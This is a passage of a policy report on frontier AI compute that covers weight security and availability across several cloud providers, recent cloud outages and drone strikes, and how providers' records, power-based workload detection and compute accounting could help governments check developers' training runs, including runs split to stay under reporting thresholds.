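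Scale is one reason. A Blackwell server can encrypt the direct links among up to eight chips, so a run on 100,000 chips would involve at least 12,500 groups. The groups constantly exchange corrections to the weights over a wider network, which needs its own protection. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the newer Vera Rubin system extends confidential computing to a whole rack of 72 chips. The same run would still need almost 1,400 racks.

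Training software also changes more often than a small program that loads a finished model. Researchers fix bugs, try new methods and inspect partly trained models, and each change to the protected code needs a new approval. The system must encrypt every checkpoint before saving it. Otherwise, the training site will hold readable copies even if the lab protects the finished model well.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest two ways to deal with this. The lab can train inside protected hardware, or it can secure the training site as well as possible, encrypt the finished model, and then destroy the readable copies. The second option is more realistic on current hardware. It works better for a lab that trains at one provider and serves from others than for a lab that splits a training run across providers, because only the training provider would need to hold weights outside protected hardware.

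## When do several suppliers make a lab safer?

So far, this report has mostly treated an added provider as one more place where attackers could steal weights. Labs also need to stop attackers from altering their models or making them unusable, and Thiergart and colleagues want the SL5 draft to address both harms. Security engineers call the three goals confidentiality (secrecy), integrity and availability. Using several suppliers can help with each of them, but an arrangement that helps with one may make another worse.

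### Alternatives and layers

Two suppliers are alternatives if either can do the job alone, as when a lab can serve its model from Amazon or Google. The service then stops only if both fail, but a thief needs to get past the security of only one. Suppliers are layers if a thief has to get past both. This makes theft harder, but the service stops if either supplier fails.

Suppose each supplier has a 1% chance of being beaten by a thief in a given year and is unavailable 0.1% of the time, and that the suppliers' failures are independent. These figures are illustrative:

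| Arrangement | Chance of theft in a year | Time unavailable in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 1% | 8.8 hours |
| Two alternatives | 2.0% | 32 seconds |
| Two layers | 0.01% | 17.5 hours |

The SL5 draft layers two encryption devices from different manufacturers, following a principle the NSA calls the "Rule of Two". An attacker who knows a flaw in the first device still has to break the encryption added by the second. But different manufacturers may build on the same open-source code. If each layer has a 1% risk of being broken and the two risks are independent, the chance of an attacker breaking both is 0.01%. If a shared flaw accounts for 0.2 percentage points of each layer's risk, that chance rises to about 0.2%.

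The draft takes its general wording on diversity from NIST's catalogue of security controls. In control SR-3(1), NIST tells organisations to "employ a diverse set of sources" for parts and services they select, which it expects to make the supply chain harder to attack and replacement parts easier to find. In SC-29, it calls for "a diverse set of information technologies", so that an attack on one component is less likely to work on the rest. NIST also warns that more diversity "may add complexity and management overhead that could ultimately lead to mistakes".

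Thiergart and colleagues apply SC-29 only to the encryption devices. They want diverse suppliers for critical components where feasible, and accept other protections where the market offers little choice. Neither control justifies keeping readable weights with several cloud providers. A related NIST control, PL-8(2), requires an organisation to get the security controls at different layers from different suppliers, according to myctrl.tools' *PL-8(2) Security and Privacy Architectures*.

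A lab can use cloud providers as layers of defense by storing the encrypted weights with one company and the decryption key with another. A thief then needs to break into both to read the stored weights. This protection ends when a machine decrypts the weights to load the model.

A lab can get some of the benefits of both arrangements for the key itself by using a technique called secret sharing to divide it into three pieces. Any two pieces recover the key, and one alone reveals nothing. If each of three suppliers holds one piece, then under the same illustrative figures the yearly chance of someone stealing the key is about 0.03%, and the key is unavailable to the lab for a total of about a minute and a half a year. Both results are much better than with one supplier. But this method can't protect a model while it is answering requests, because a running model needs the whole set of weights.

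A second provider gives a lab only limited help in protecting a model's integrity. The lab could compare the hashes of the weight files at the two providers, and a difference would show that someone had changed one of them. But it could get the same warning with one provider by keeping its own trusted copy of the hash. It could also send the same questions to both sites and compare the answers, but different chips round numbers differently, so small differences wouldn't prove tampering. Each added provider that serves the model is also another place where an attacker could alter it.

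### The monoculture argument

The general case for diversity became prominent in a dispute about Microsoft. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that a software "monoculture", in which nearly all computers run the same system, endangers society as planting a single crop variety endangers a farmer. A worm such as Slammer could spread quickly because its targets were so predictable. An industry association that had opposed Microsoft during its antitrust case published the paper, though the association said the seven authors had reached their conclusions independently.

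Geer and colleagues distinguished redundancy from diversity. Redundancy means having a spare, which works well against random faults such as a broken disk but does little against an attack that exploits a flaw in every copy. Protecting against that kind of attack requires diversity, which means having spares of a different kind. Three data centres running the same faulty software can therefore provide much less protection than an organisation would expect from three sites.

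The paper's argument was about ordinary computers, which are too numerous to guard individually. It recommended concentrating protection around unique and valuable targets, such as flight-control computers. A frontier model's weights are closer to those targets, so the paper gives little support for spreading them around. It gives more support for running the model on varied machines.

Geer and Aucsmith debated the paper that year in *Monoculture* (2003). Aucsmith replied that diversity costs money and adds complexity. He pointed out that an airline standardises its aircraft to save on purchasing and maintenance, even though a design defect could ground the whole fleet.

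One of the 2003 authors later published a more detailed reply. Schneier, in *Software Monoculture* (2010), identified three flaws in the original argument:

- Computers running the same software still differ in their settings, firewalls and updates. The Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims.
- Experts can secure one system better than less expert staff can secure two.
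- Having two or three varieties adds little diversity, while attackers can choose the weakest.

The third objection applies when providers are alternatives, but not when they are layers, because an attacker must then breach more than the weakest one. It also mainly concerns attacks. A second provider can help a great deal during an outage if the two providers' outages are unrelated.

*Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) reports the conclusions of an October 2007 workshop for the US Air Force, which planned to standardise its desktop computers. The conclusions help to explain when each side is right. Uniformity helps against attacks on bad settings, because experts can prepare one configuration carefully. Diversity helps against attacks on flaws in the software itself, but it can worsen attacks that use one machine's trusted position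 to reach others.

The workshop also examined software that varies its own internal layout at random. An attack written for one layout will often crash software that has another, so an attempted theft causes an outage instead. That could be a good trade for a lab protecting its weights, but it suited the Air Force less well because its computers had to keep working in combat.

The participants had no data on which type of attack was most common. They expected a state to use easy attacks on insecure settings for as long as those worked, then turn to software flaws. This suggests that a second provider is more likely to help a lab after it has secured its settings.

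### How much downtime does a second provider prevent?

The 32-second figure in the first table depends heavily on each of three assumptions: the providers fail independently, either one can carry the whole load, and the switch between them always works.

Suppose each provider is still unavailable 0.1% of the time, but a common cause takes both down at once for 0.02% of the time. The lab is then without service for about 1.8 hours a year, which is a fifth of the 8.8 hours with one provider but roughly 200 times as long as if their failures were independent. To reduce this much further, the lab has to find and remove the causes the two providers share, because reducing failures that affect only one of them hardly helps.

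If failures are independent but each provider has only enough chips for half the lab's customers, half the customers lose service when one provider fails. One half or the other is without service for 17.5 hours a year, whereas a single provider would leave all customers without service for 8.8 hours. The second provider makes complete outages very rare, but the average customer loses the same amount of service.

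To survive the loss of one provider without turning anyone away, a lab with its chips spread evenly across *n* providers needs

total capacity = normal load × *n* / (*n* − 1)

To carry its full normal load after losing any one provider, a lab that splits capacity evenly needs total capacity of twice that load with two providers, 1.5 times with three and about 1.33 times with four. Adding providers reduces the cost of spare capacity, but each one that can take over needs access to the model weights.

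Frontier labs have an advantage here, because they can interrupt much of their research. Downing reported that less than a third of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. For example, a lab might have 100 units of computing power, split evenly between two providers, and use 30 for customers and 70 for research. If one provider fails, the lab can use 30 of the 50 units at the other to serve every customer and continue some research with the remaining 20. The lab loses research time but doesn't need to keep spare chips idle. This works only if the research machines can run the customer model and the lab is willing to put that model's weights on them.

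The switch to a backup provider can also fail. If it works only nine times out of ten, the lab loses about 53 minutes of service a year instead of 32 seconds, even if the backup has enough capacity and the providers fail independently. Practising the switch could therefore reduce downtime more than adding a third provider.

### The outages of October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025, AWS's Northern Virginia region had a failure that lasted about 14 and a half hours and affected different services at different times. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Software has to keep DynamoDB's entries up to date in DNS, the system that translates internet names into machine addresses.

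One program regularly made a new plan listing the database's addresses, and three independent copies of another program applied these plans. One copy was unusually slow and replaced a new plan with an old one. At about the same time, a second copy was deleting old plans and deleted the one now in use. This removed every address for the database. The software couldn't repair the error, so staff had to fix it by hand.

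AWS ran three copies to make the system more reliable, but they all had the same flaw, and the system failed when two of them interfered with each other. Geer and colleagues described this problem, in which more copies of the same thing offer little protection against a fault they share. The region had also failed for hours four years earlier, again starting with DNS errors, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

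Machines that were already running kept working, so a model loaded before the failure could in principle have kept answering requests. Starting new machines was unreliable until early afternoon, and some customers couldn't sign in to manage their systems. A lab that needed to start its backup in Northern Virginia, or whose backup elsewhere depended on an AWS key service there, could have been unable to use that backup.

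Automatic switching made matters worse for some customers. AWS's load balancers, which spread requests across machines, wrongly marked some working machines as unhealthy and took them out of service, leaving some applications with too few machines to carry their load. AWS engineers restored the capacity by turning off the automatic switching.

The AI search company Perplexity was investigating errors six minutes after AWS's trouble began at 06:48 UTC, and soon traced them to AWS, according to Pingoru's *Perplexity incident* (2025). The errors affected its website and its programming interface for developers for about three hours. A second disruption to the website that day, which Perplexity also linked to AWS, lasted about five hours, according to IsDown's *Outage in Perplexity* (2025).

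There appears to be no public account that would allow a fair comparison with labs that had working copies of their models on several clouds during the AWS outage. EMARKETER's *Google, Anthropic partner as AWS faces reliability doubts* used the outage to argue for multiple providers, after Anthropic's chip deal with Google that month. The argument is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that using several providers kept Claude running.

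IDM's *Don't Let the AWS Outage Erode Your Trust in the Cloud* instead advised companies to avoid the complexity of using several providers unless regulators require it, and to practise switching to another region of the same provider. In this outage, a second AWS region would have protected most services. But the incident wasn't completely confined to Northern Virginia, as IDM claimed it was. AWS reported that some customers elsewhere couldn't sign in to its management console, and that users of one database service in every region temporarily couldn't run queries with a common type of login.

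Microsoft's Azure also had a large outage, on 29 October. A lab able to run fully on either AWS or Azure would have had at least one of them available during each outage. A second provider helps in cases like this, although two outages are too few to establish that the providers fail independently.

However, some services need both clouds to work. According to a postmortem quoted by the journalist Wilkins, Azure's failure disrupted services that also used AWS for some components. A company can easily end up in this position by keeping its sign-in system on one cloud and its model on the other, so that an outage at either provider disrupts its service.

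Lists of services affected by an outage are weak evidence of who depends on which cloud provider. Wilkins removed some services from his article because their disruption was unconfirmed, and early coverage of the Azure outage also linked it to AWS.

### Physical attacks in 2026

Drones struck two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates at the start of March 2026, and a third strike landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS first said only that "objects" had hit a site and caused "sparks and fire". On 2 March, it confirmed that drones were responsible, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*.

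The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water used to put out fires caused more damage, according to Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE* (2026). Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that AWS expected a long recovery.

Cloud providers divide a region into availability zones, groups of data centres with separate power and other systems, so a local accident shouldn't disable more than one zone. Customers reported outages in two zones of the UAE region, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Separating the zones could not protect customers from a deliberate campaign against the area.

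A second provider with a data centre in the same city would have faced much the same danger. Distance matters more here than who owns the data centre, and AWS itself advised moving work to other regions. Those regions need to be far enough away, because the strikes affected two countries. According to Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026), drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again later in March, though AWS didn't confirm whether its buildings had been damaged.

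None of these accounts identifies a frontier lab that lost service or weights, but they show that a data centre can become a military target, a risk that few estimates of 0.1% downtime would include. They also suggest that a lab waiting until an attack to arrange spare capacity would have to compete with other customers for it.

The table compares two backup plans, a distant region of the same provider and a second provider. The entries are inferences from these cases and from how the systems work.

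| Failure | Distant region, same provider | Second provider |
|---|---|---|
| Software fault in one region, as at AWS in 2025 | Mostly helps | Helps |
| Fault in a provider's central systems | Probably doesn't help | Helps |
| Drone strikes on a region | Helps | Helps if its site is elsewhere |
| Provider breached or hostile | Doesn't help | Keeps the service running |
| Flaw in one maker's chip software | Doesn't help if the chips are the same | Helps only with different chips |
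| Long interruption to chipmaking in Taiwan | Doesn't help | Doesn't help much |

As the last two rows show, Anthropic gets limited diversity from its many suppliers because several of them rely on the same kinds of chip. Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that it depends on advanced chip manufacturing in Taiwan, particularly by TSMC, according to NDTV Profit. An interruption there could delay new machines at several providers at once, though it wouldn't shut down existing ones.

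### Leaving a provider

A second provider may be most valuable when a lab no longer trusts the first. Attackers may have broken into the first provider's systems, or a contract dispute, government pressure or competition may have made the provider hostile. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud providers could favour their own AI models over Claude in pricing or access to computing capacity, according to NDTV Profit. A lab that can credibly threaten to leave has a better chance of preventing such favouritism.

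A lab that moves to another supplier after a breach can keep its service running, stop sending new models to the compromised site, and avoid using machines that an attacker may have altered, though moving doesn't undo a theft. In the 2023 Microsoft intrusion, a customer with another email service ready could at least have used it for new messages while Microsoft investigated.

The lab has to do most of the work before the emergency. It needs software that runs on the second provider's chips, and Anthropic has an advantage because it already distributes work across four companies' chips. The lab also has to avoid depending on the first provider's own services, such as sign-in, storage and key management. Otherwise, it may run the same model on two clouds but find that only one of them can approve the release of the decryption key. Geer and colleagues described a similar problem at Microsoft,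 whose products were so closely connected that any one of them was hard to replace.

It also needs enough capacity at the second provider, which minimum-spend contracts like Anthropic's with Amazon and Google may discourage. A lab with such a contract could have to keep paying a provider it had stopped using while buying replacement chips elsewhere, unless a breach or hostile act let it end the contract.

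The lab then has to test the switch by moving real customers, because a backup that starts correctly with no users may fail under a full load. A small oversight can easily defeat a backup. During the 2025 outage, AWS's customer support system moved to another region as planned, but then wrongly blocked legitimate users. AWS had designed the system to bypass an account-checking service that didn't respond, but the service returned wrong information instead. The lab should also rehearse leaving the first provider without its cooperation, with the lab's accounts there locked and its logs out of reach. That requires keeping copies of the logs elsewhere.

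The fastest backup is a second site with the model already loaded, but this makes the weights harder to keep secret. The lab can reduce the risk by storing only an encrypted copy there and releasing the key in an emergency. It could also copy the weights only when needed, since a two-terabyte file takes less than three minutes to send over a link of 100 gigabits per second. Starting thousands of machines and loading the model onto them would probably take longer than the transfer. The lab has to decide how much downtime it will accept to have one fewer readable copy during normal operation.

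## What can a cloud provider tell a government about an AI developer?

Suppose an AI developer does all its work on one provider's machines, and a government asks how large its latest training run was. The developer could understate the size or leave the run out. The government can also ask the provider, which keeps its own records for billing. Checking the developer's answer gets harder when the work is split among several providers, but even when there is only one, its records leave out a good deal.

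### The provider as a go-between

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require compute providers to verify who their customers are and keep records of them, as know-your-customer (KYC) rules require of banks. One motive was that Chinese companies that export controls stopped from buying advanced US chips could still rent them. Renting chips out also leaves a government with more control than exporting them, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, while an exporter can't recall a chip.

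The duties would apply above a threshold of total computation, at first about the amount used to train GPT-4. The provider would check the customer's incorporation papers, directors and ultimate owners, ask what the computing was for, and look into anyone the customer sublet it to. It would then watch for use that didn't fit the stated purpose, and report customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government. Most of the identity checks would be trivial for a famous lab, but they matter more when an unknown company orders thousands of chips.

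Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, expanded this into four roles for a provider:

| Role | What the provider does | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects buildings, hardware and networks | Good enough against opportunistic attackers, not against expert state groups |
| Record keeper | Keeps records of who used how much computing | High; providers already do this |
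| Verifier | Checks who customers are and what they say about their work | Likely for identity, type of work and amount of computing; not for code or data |
| Enforcer | Limits or cuts off computing | High for a whole account; not yet possible for a single model |

A law could require cloud providers to report every large training run to the government, or only to keep records and hand them over in response to a legal order.

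The main argument for involving cloud providers in oversight is that governments otherwise depend on what AI developers report about themselves. Few companies run clusters large enough for frontier training, so a regulator would have only a handful to deal with. Airlines do a similar job when they check passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them.

Banking is a less encouraging precedent. According to Egan and Heim, US regulators didn't enforce banks' reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston, but customers also became more evasive. Some split their transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold ("structuring").

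### What the provider can see

Heim and colleagues interviewed cloud companies and read their privacy policies to find out what information they hold:

| Information | Does the provider have it? | Could a developer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | To some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
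| How busy the chips and their memory are | Some providers do | To some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, training data, weights | Normally not | Not applicable |

The last row describes what providers are allowed and set up to inspect. They might be able to access more than that, and a legal order can override those limits.

The type of rental also affects what the provider can observe. In a "bare metal" rental, the customer runs all the software on the machine. The provider still controls the network and can measure power use, but it has more trouble reading the chips' activity. A frontier lab that rents a whole site may well use this arrangement.

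A cloud provider's records are much better evidence of how much computing a developer used than of what it made. Suppose two developers each train a model on 50,000 chips for two months. One model can help design a pathogen and the other only translates documents. The provider's records could look almost the same for both. The provider also wouldn't know whether either developer had run the safety tests it claimed to have run.

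### Telling training from serving

A government that regulates training needs to know whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' requests. Heim and colleagues call sorting jobs this way workload classification. They expected a frontier training run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic between machines and little traffic to the internet. The load from answering requests rises and falls with demand.

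Classifiers reached 95% accuracy on data from the MIT Supercloud, a research cluster, but they were distinguishing AI jobs across ten model architectures, a different task from telling training from serving. The labelled data covered 3,430 jobs, according to *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022). *Developing a Series of AI Challenges* (2022) describes the cluster as having 224 machines with two Nvidia chips each, or 448 chips in total. Colossus 1 has about 500 times as many chips.

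Heim and colleagues had three doubts about applying such results to frontier clusters. The researchers in those studies had mostly run the jobs themselves, probably with more uniform software and data than real customers use. The studies covered few types and sizes of hardware. And even a 5% error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

Newer tests come closer to answering the question a regulator would ask. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo, 2026) measured the power drawn by a single Nvidia H200 chip in 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Its classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. Training was easiest to recognise when the chip updated the model's weights. An outside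 sensor also has an advantage over the chip's own software readings, which an operator can fake.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied a whole site, though only in simulation. When thousands of chips train a model together, they repeat the same steps in sync, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular pattern. A meter taking two readings a second was enough to detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false alarm rate.

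Kimpson and his co-authors also tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The only one that worked was varying the work in each step by extreme amounts. In its strongest form, this hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detector still caught at least 87% of the runs. In small-scale training, a developer using this method also needed 93–267% more computation to get an equally good model. If that held at frontier scale, hiding a run that would normally use $100 million of computing could cost at least another $93 million.

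*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses readings from the chips themselves and a deliberately difficult set of jobs, in which 59 of the 93 training jobs were disguised as something else. It also cites WAVE, a method that identifies inference jobs with 87–93% accuracy but adds 1,200–5,300% overhead, which no lab would tolerate on a cluster in constant use.

The evidence that ordinary large training runs can be detected is therefore stronger than in 2024. But Gargiulo tested one chip and Kimpson's team tested a simulation, so neither study shows how well a classifier would work on a real cluster of 100,000 chips. The training method may also affect detection, because machines that rarely exchange updates don't need to stay synchronized.

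Reinforcement learning is a harder problem because part of the training is inference. Even if a classifier labeled every job at a site correctly, the provider could still miss that the site was contributing to a training run.

Heim and colleagues suggest a partial solution in which developers declare what they plan to do and providers check whether the machines' behaviour fits. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) applies this idea to the electric current supplied to an H200 GPU. A declaration gives the provider a specific claim to test and makes it harder for a developer that lied to call it a misunderstanding.

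### Counting the computation

Compute accounting means estimating how much computation a customer has used. The simplest method is the hardware formula from the first section (chips × peak speed × utilisation × running time). The provider can assume a typical utilisation or estimate it from power use, network traffic or counters in the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes meters built into the chips that would sign their readings, so a regulator could check where they came from.

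Heim and colleagues give an example based on a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, from a US executive order that the Trump administration later revoked. They say that a customer would need around 60,000 Nvidia H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilisation, to reach it. The H100's usual peak for 16-bit arithmetic is 989 teraFLOP per second (a teraFLOP is 10¹² FLOP), which gives

60,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.34 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

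That is well over the threshold, which the chips would reach after about 57 days. The example doesn't give a peak speed, and no other assumption in the paper reconciles the figures. They would agree if the peak speed were about 630 teraFLOP per second, or if utilisation were about 22%.

The discrepancy doesn't weaken the argument for compute accounting, but it shows how much the estimate depends on its assumptions. The same chips would reach 0.9 × 10²⁶, just below the threshold, at 20% utilisation and 2.3 × 10²⁶ at 50%. The number format also matters, because an H100 can run about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic.

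A customer's total computation also includes computation that wasn't used to train the final model. Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times as much computation as training it. A developer that used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP might therefore have trained its model with anywhere from 0.75 × 10²⁶ to 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which could be above or below the threshold.

A customer's total compute use is most useful for ruling out large training runs. A customer that has used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total on a provider's machines can't have trained a 10²⁶ FLOP model on them. Egan and Heim suggested warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of the threshold, and expected most customers to be either far below it or far above it.

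A provider can tell a government much less about the largest labs from their total compute use alone. If all 220,000 chips at Colossus 1 were H100s running at 34% of peak, they would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 16 days, whether they were training a model or serving one. A provider that counted only chip-hours would have to flag such a customer almost permanently, and would need workload classification to report anything more useful.

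### Privacy and encrypted work

Developers have good reason to keep even basic usage records private. A record of three months of steady load on 100,000 chips could reveal that a new model is on the way, and several cloud providers compete with the developers they host. Giving the records to a government adds another place they could leak from.

Heim and colleagues reply that the rules would apply only to a few very large corporate customers and would mostly use information that providers already hold. The provider could keep the details to itself unless it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This limits the intrusion but also means the government would learn little about developers that appeared to follow the rules.

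Confidential computing uses encryption and can keep a developer's code, data and weights secret from a cloud provider. The provider still bills for the chips, supplies their power and carries their traffic, so it would know who rented them and for how long. It might lose some readings from inside the machines, which would make it harder to classify the workload.

The same hardware could also let a developer prove things that a provider cannot see today. The hardware could sign a statement that a particular safety test ran and produced a particular result, without revealing the model. Heim and colleagues say nobody has fully validated these techniques in real use. The 2025 attacks on trusted hardware could also let someone forge such a statement.

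### Constitutional limits in the United States

Lu (2025) concludes in *Compute Monitoring*, a student note in a Harvard law journal, that the US government could probably require cloud providers to share usage and billing data, but that forcing them to open encrypted files would raise serious constitutional problems.

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, but under the third-party doctrine it generally doesn't protect information that people voluntarily give to a company. In 1979, the Supreme Court applied this doctrine to the phone numbers a person dials, which the telephone company records anyway. Lu argues that records of computing purchases are similar. Encrypted training data is more like a locked box, because the customer has taken steps to conceal it.

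Courts haven't settled whether encrypting data gives it Fourth Amendment protection, and the legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that it doesn't. Much may also depend on why the provider is searching a customer's files. A company that investigates a breach of its own terms usually acts as a private party. If a law forces it to search files in ways it otherwise wouldn't, a court may treat it as an agent of the government, and the Fourth Amendment would then apply.

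Providers could raise a separate objection under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. Courts usually allow rules that require companies to disclose plain facts, such as the date and size of a training run. A rule that required providers to judge whether a model could help with cyberattacks would be easier to challenge, because that judgment is an opinion.

Lu thinks an order to build a general decryption tool would probably be unconstitutional, since writing code can count as speech. This is more disputed, because many courts protect code only when it expresses something. In the best-known test, Apple resisted a 2016 order to help the FBI unlock an iPhone, but the FBI got in another way and the case ended without a ruling.

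The note is one author's reading of unsettled US law, but its practical advice fits the technical evidence, because the facts that are easiest to defend in court are also the ones providers can measure best. Lu acknowledges that a scheme limited to those facts may tell regulators less about real danger.

### False alarms

Even an accurate detector can produce many false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose a regulator monitors 1,000 large jobs, of which 10 are training runs that the developers have failed to report. With the 96% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate from the power simulation, the detector would flag about 10 of the unreported runs and about 10 other jobs, so about half the alarms would be false.

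Detection improves when the provider monitors jobs for longer. The day-long test against the strongest disguise had a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. At that rate, the detector would find about nine of the 10 hidden runs and wrongly flag about one job.

The harm from a false alarm depends on the response to it. Heim and colleagues recommend further investigation when a classification is uncertain, and the provider could begin by asking the customer to explain. It could do this for a few dozen large customers. Automatically stopping a job would be much riskier, because a mistake could interrupt a service that millions of people use.

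### Developers that own their machines

Google trains its models mostly in its own data centres, so no outside provider could contradict what it tells a government. Heim and colleagues say the rules should also cover a company's use of its own data centres, and that regulators may need direct inspections or protection for whistleblowers. A provider with a large financial stake in its customer poses a similar but milder problem, because it may not want to report that customer.

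Kimpson and colleagues designed a method that uses power meters for a regulator that doesn't trust the site's operator. A meter could reveal that training was taking place, but a government would have to know about the site and have the right to install one.

Some developers have arrangements between owning and renting. Under Anthropic Direct, the building's operator would know how much electricity the site used and who entered it. But it wouldn't necessarily bill Anthropic by the chip-hour or run the control plane, so it might lack the records that make an ordinary cloud provider useful to a government.

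## What goes unseen when training is split among providers?

When a lab trains one model on several providers' machines, each provider's records can be accurate and still lead a government to underestimate the model's size, because they cover only part of the training. The lab knows the total computing used and can report it. The providers' records matter when the government wants to check that report, or when the lab hasn't made one.

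### Ordinary splitting and structuring

Labs have commercial reasons to divide their training. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, estimate that the largest runs need well above 100 megawatts of power and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Few places can supply that much. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* points out that power is easier to find when the load is spread over several counties or states. A lab short of chips may also train wherever it can get them soonest.

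Compute structuring means splitting a training run among providers to keep each one's part below a reporting threshold. Egan and Heim note that the US made the equivalent practice in banking a crime, but the offence depends on the customer's purpose. A shop that deposits $8,000 every evening because that is what it earns has done nothing wrong, even if its bank records look like a money launderer's. Similarly, a provider can't tell from its computing records why a customer also rents elsewhere.

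Anthropic's contracts look like ordinary splitting, given its stated commercial reasons. A famous lab would also have trouble explaining a frontier model if it had reported no large training run. Structuring seems more plausible for a developer that the government isn't already watching. Kryś and colleagues think new training methods have made structuring much more feasible, but they are unsure how likely anyone is to try it.

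### One model divided in two ways

Suppose the reporting threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP and a lab uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to make a model: 3.0 × 10²⁶ for pre-training (the stage in which the model learns from a large body of text), 1.2 × 10²⁶ for reinforcement learning, and 0.8 × 10²⁶ for running other models to write synthetic training data. Laws may differ on which of these count toward the threshold, but this example counts all three. The lab could give each job to a different provider, or divide the total evenly among six.

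| | By job, three providers | Evenly, six providers |
|---|---|---|
| Largest amount at one provider | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 0.83 × 10²⁶ |
| Providers above the threshold | Two | None |
| Sum of the amounts above the threshold | 4.2 × 10²⁶ | 0 |
| True total | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |

If the lab divides the work by job, a government that hears from the two larger providers can add their figures to get 4.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but only if it knows that both jobs were for the same model. Otherwise it may think the lab trained two models, one with 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP and one with 1.2 × 10²⁶. The third provider has even less reason to connect its work with the new model, because it hosts an existing model whose text could just as well be for paying customers.

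The government also loses some of its ability to check what the lab reports. If the lab claimed a total of 3.0 × 10²⁶, the largest provider's records would match the claim exactly. If the lab had used a single provider, that provider's records would show at least 5.0 × 10²⁶, and the lab would have to explain the difference.

Adding up every provider's records would put an upper limit on the compute used for any one model. If the lab used 20 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year for all its work, no single model could have used more than that in the year. But the lab would still have to say which jobs went into which model.

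An even split among the six providers reveals less. If the rule counts only a customer's usage at a single provider, none of the six has anything to report.

### What the rate of use gives away

Each of the six providers would still be hosting a very large customer. Using the hardware formula with 90 days of running time, 34% utilisation and an H100's usual peak speed, each one needs

(0.83 × 10²⁶) / (989 × 10¹² × 0.34 × 7,776,000) ≈ 32,000 chips

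The rougher estimate by Heim and colleagues would put the number at 50,000 chips per provider. At either figure, a customer that kept using compute at the same rate would cross the threshold after 108 days, so they want providers to estimate how fast a customer uses compute as well as how much it has used in total. Egan and Heim add that orders of this size usually go through a sales team, so the provider would probably know about the customer before the run began. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* also recommends monitoring use below the threshold for signs that customers are splitting up their use to avoid crossing it.

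The rate would be even higher if the lab moved the run from one provider to the next. If the run spent 15 days at each, every provider would host the whole cluster of about 191,000 chips during its turn, though each provider's total would still be 0.83 × 10²⁶.

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, suggest a much lower limit on speed, under which a developer would need three to four years to train a frontier model. They assume that developers want to finish within about 18 months, and that most take around 100 days. For a 10²⁶ FLOP model and a three-year limit, the maximum rate is about 1.06 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or roughly 3,100 H100s at 34% utilisation. Each provider in the six-way split would exceed that rate tenfold. To finish the run in that split within 90 days while staying under the limit at every provider, the developer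 would need 61 providers.

A limit this low would produce many false alarms. A customer that rents 3,100 chips may only be serving a model or training small ones, and Colossus 1 alone has about 70 times that many. Seferis and Fist accept the false alarms because they would rather have a regulator inspect some harmless jobs than miss a dangerous one.

The former US executive order on AI also had a speed threshold, but it applied to clusters instead of customers. Companies had to report the existence and location of any cluster with fast internal networking and a peak above 10²⁰ FLOP per second, which takes about 101,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. A single cluster large enough for the whole example run would have a peak of 1.9 × 10²⁰ and would have been reportable. Each provider's share in the six-way split has a peak of 3.2 × 10¹⁹, less than a third of the threshold. A provider that kept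 those chips in a larger cluster might have had to report it, but the government still would not have learned who was training on it.

### Would evasion take more than ten providers?

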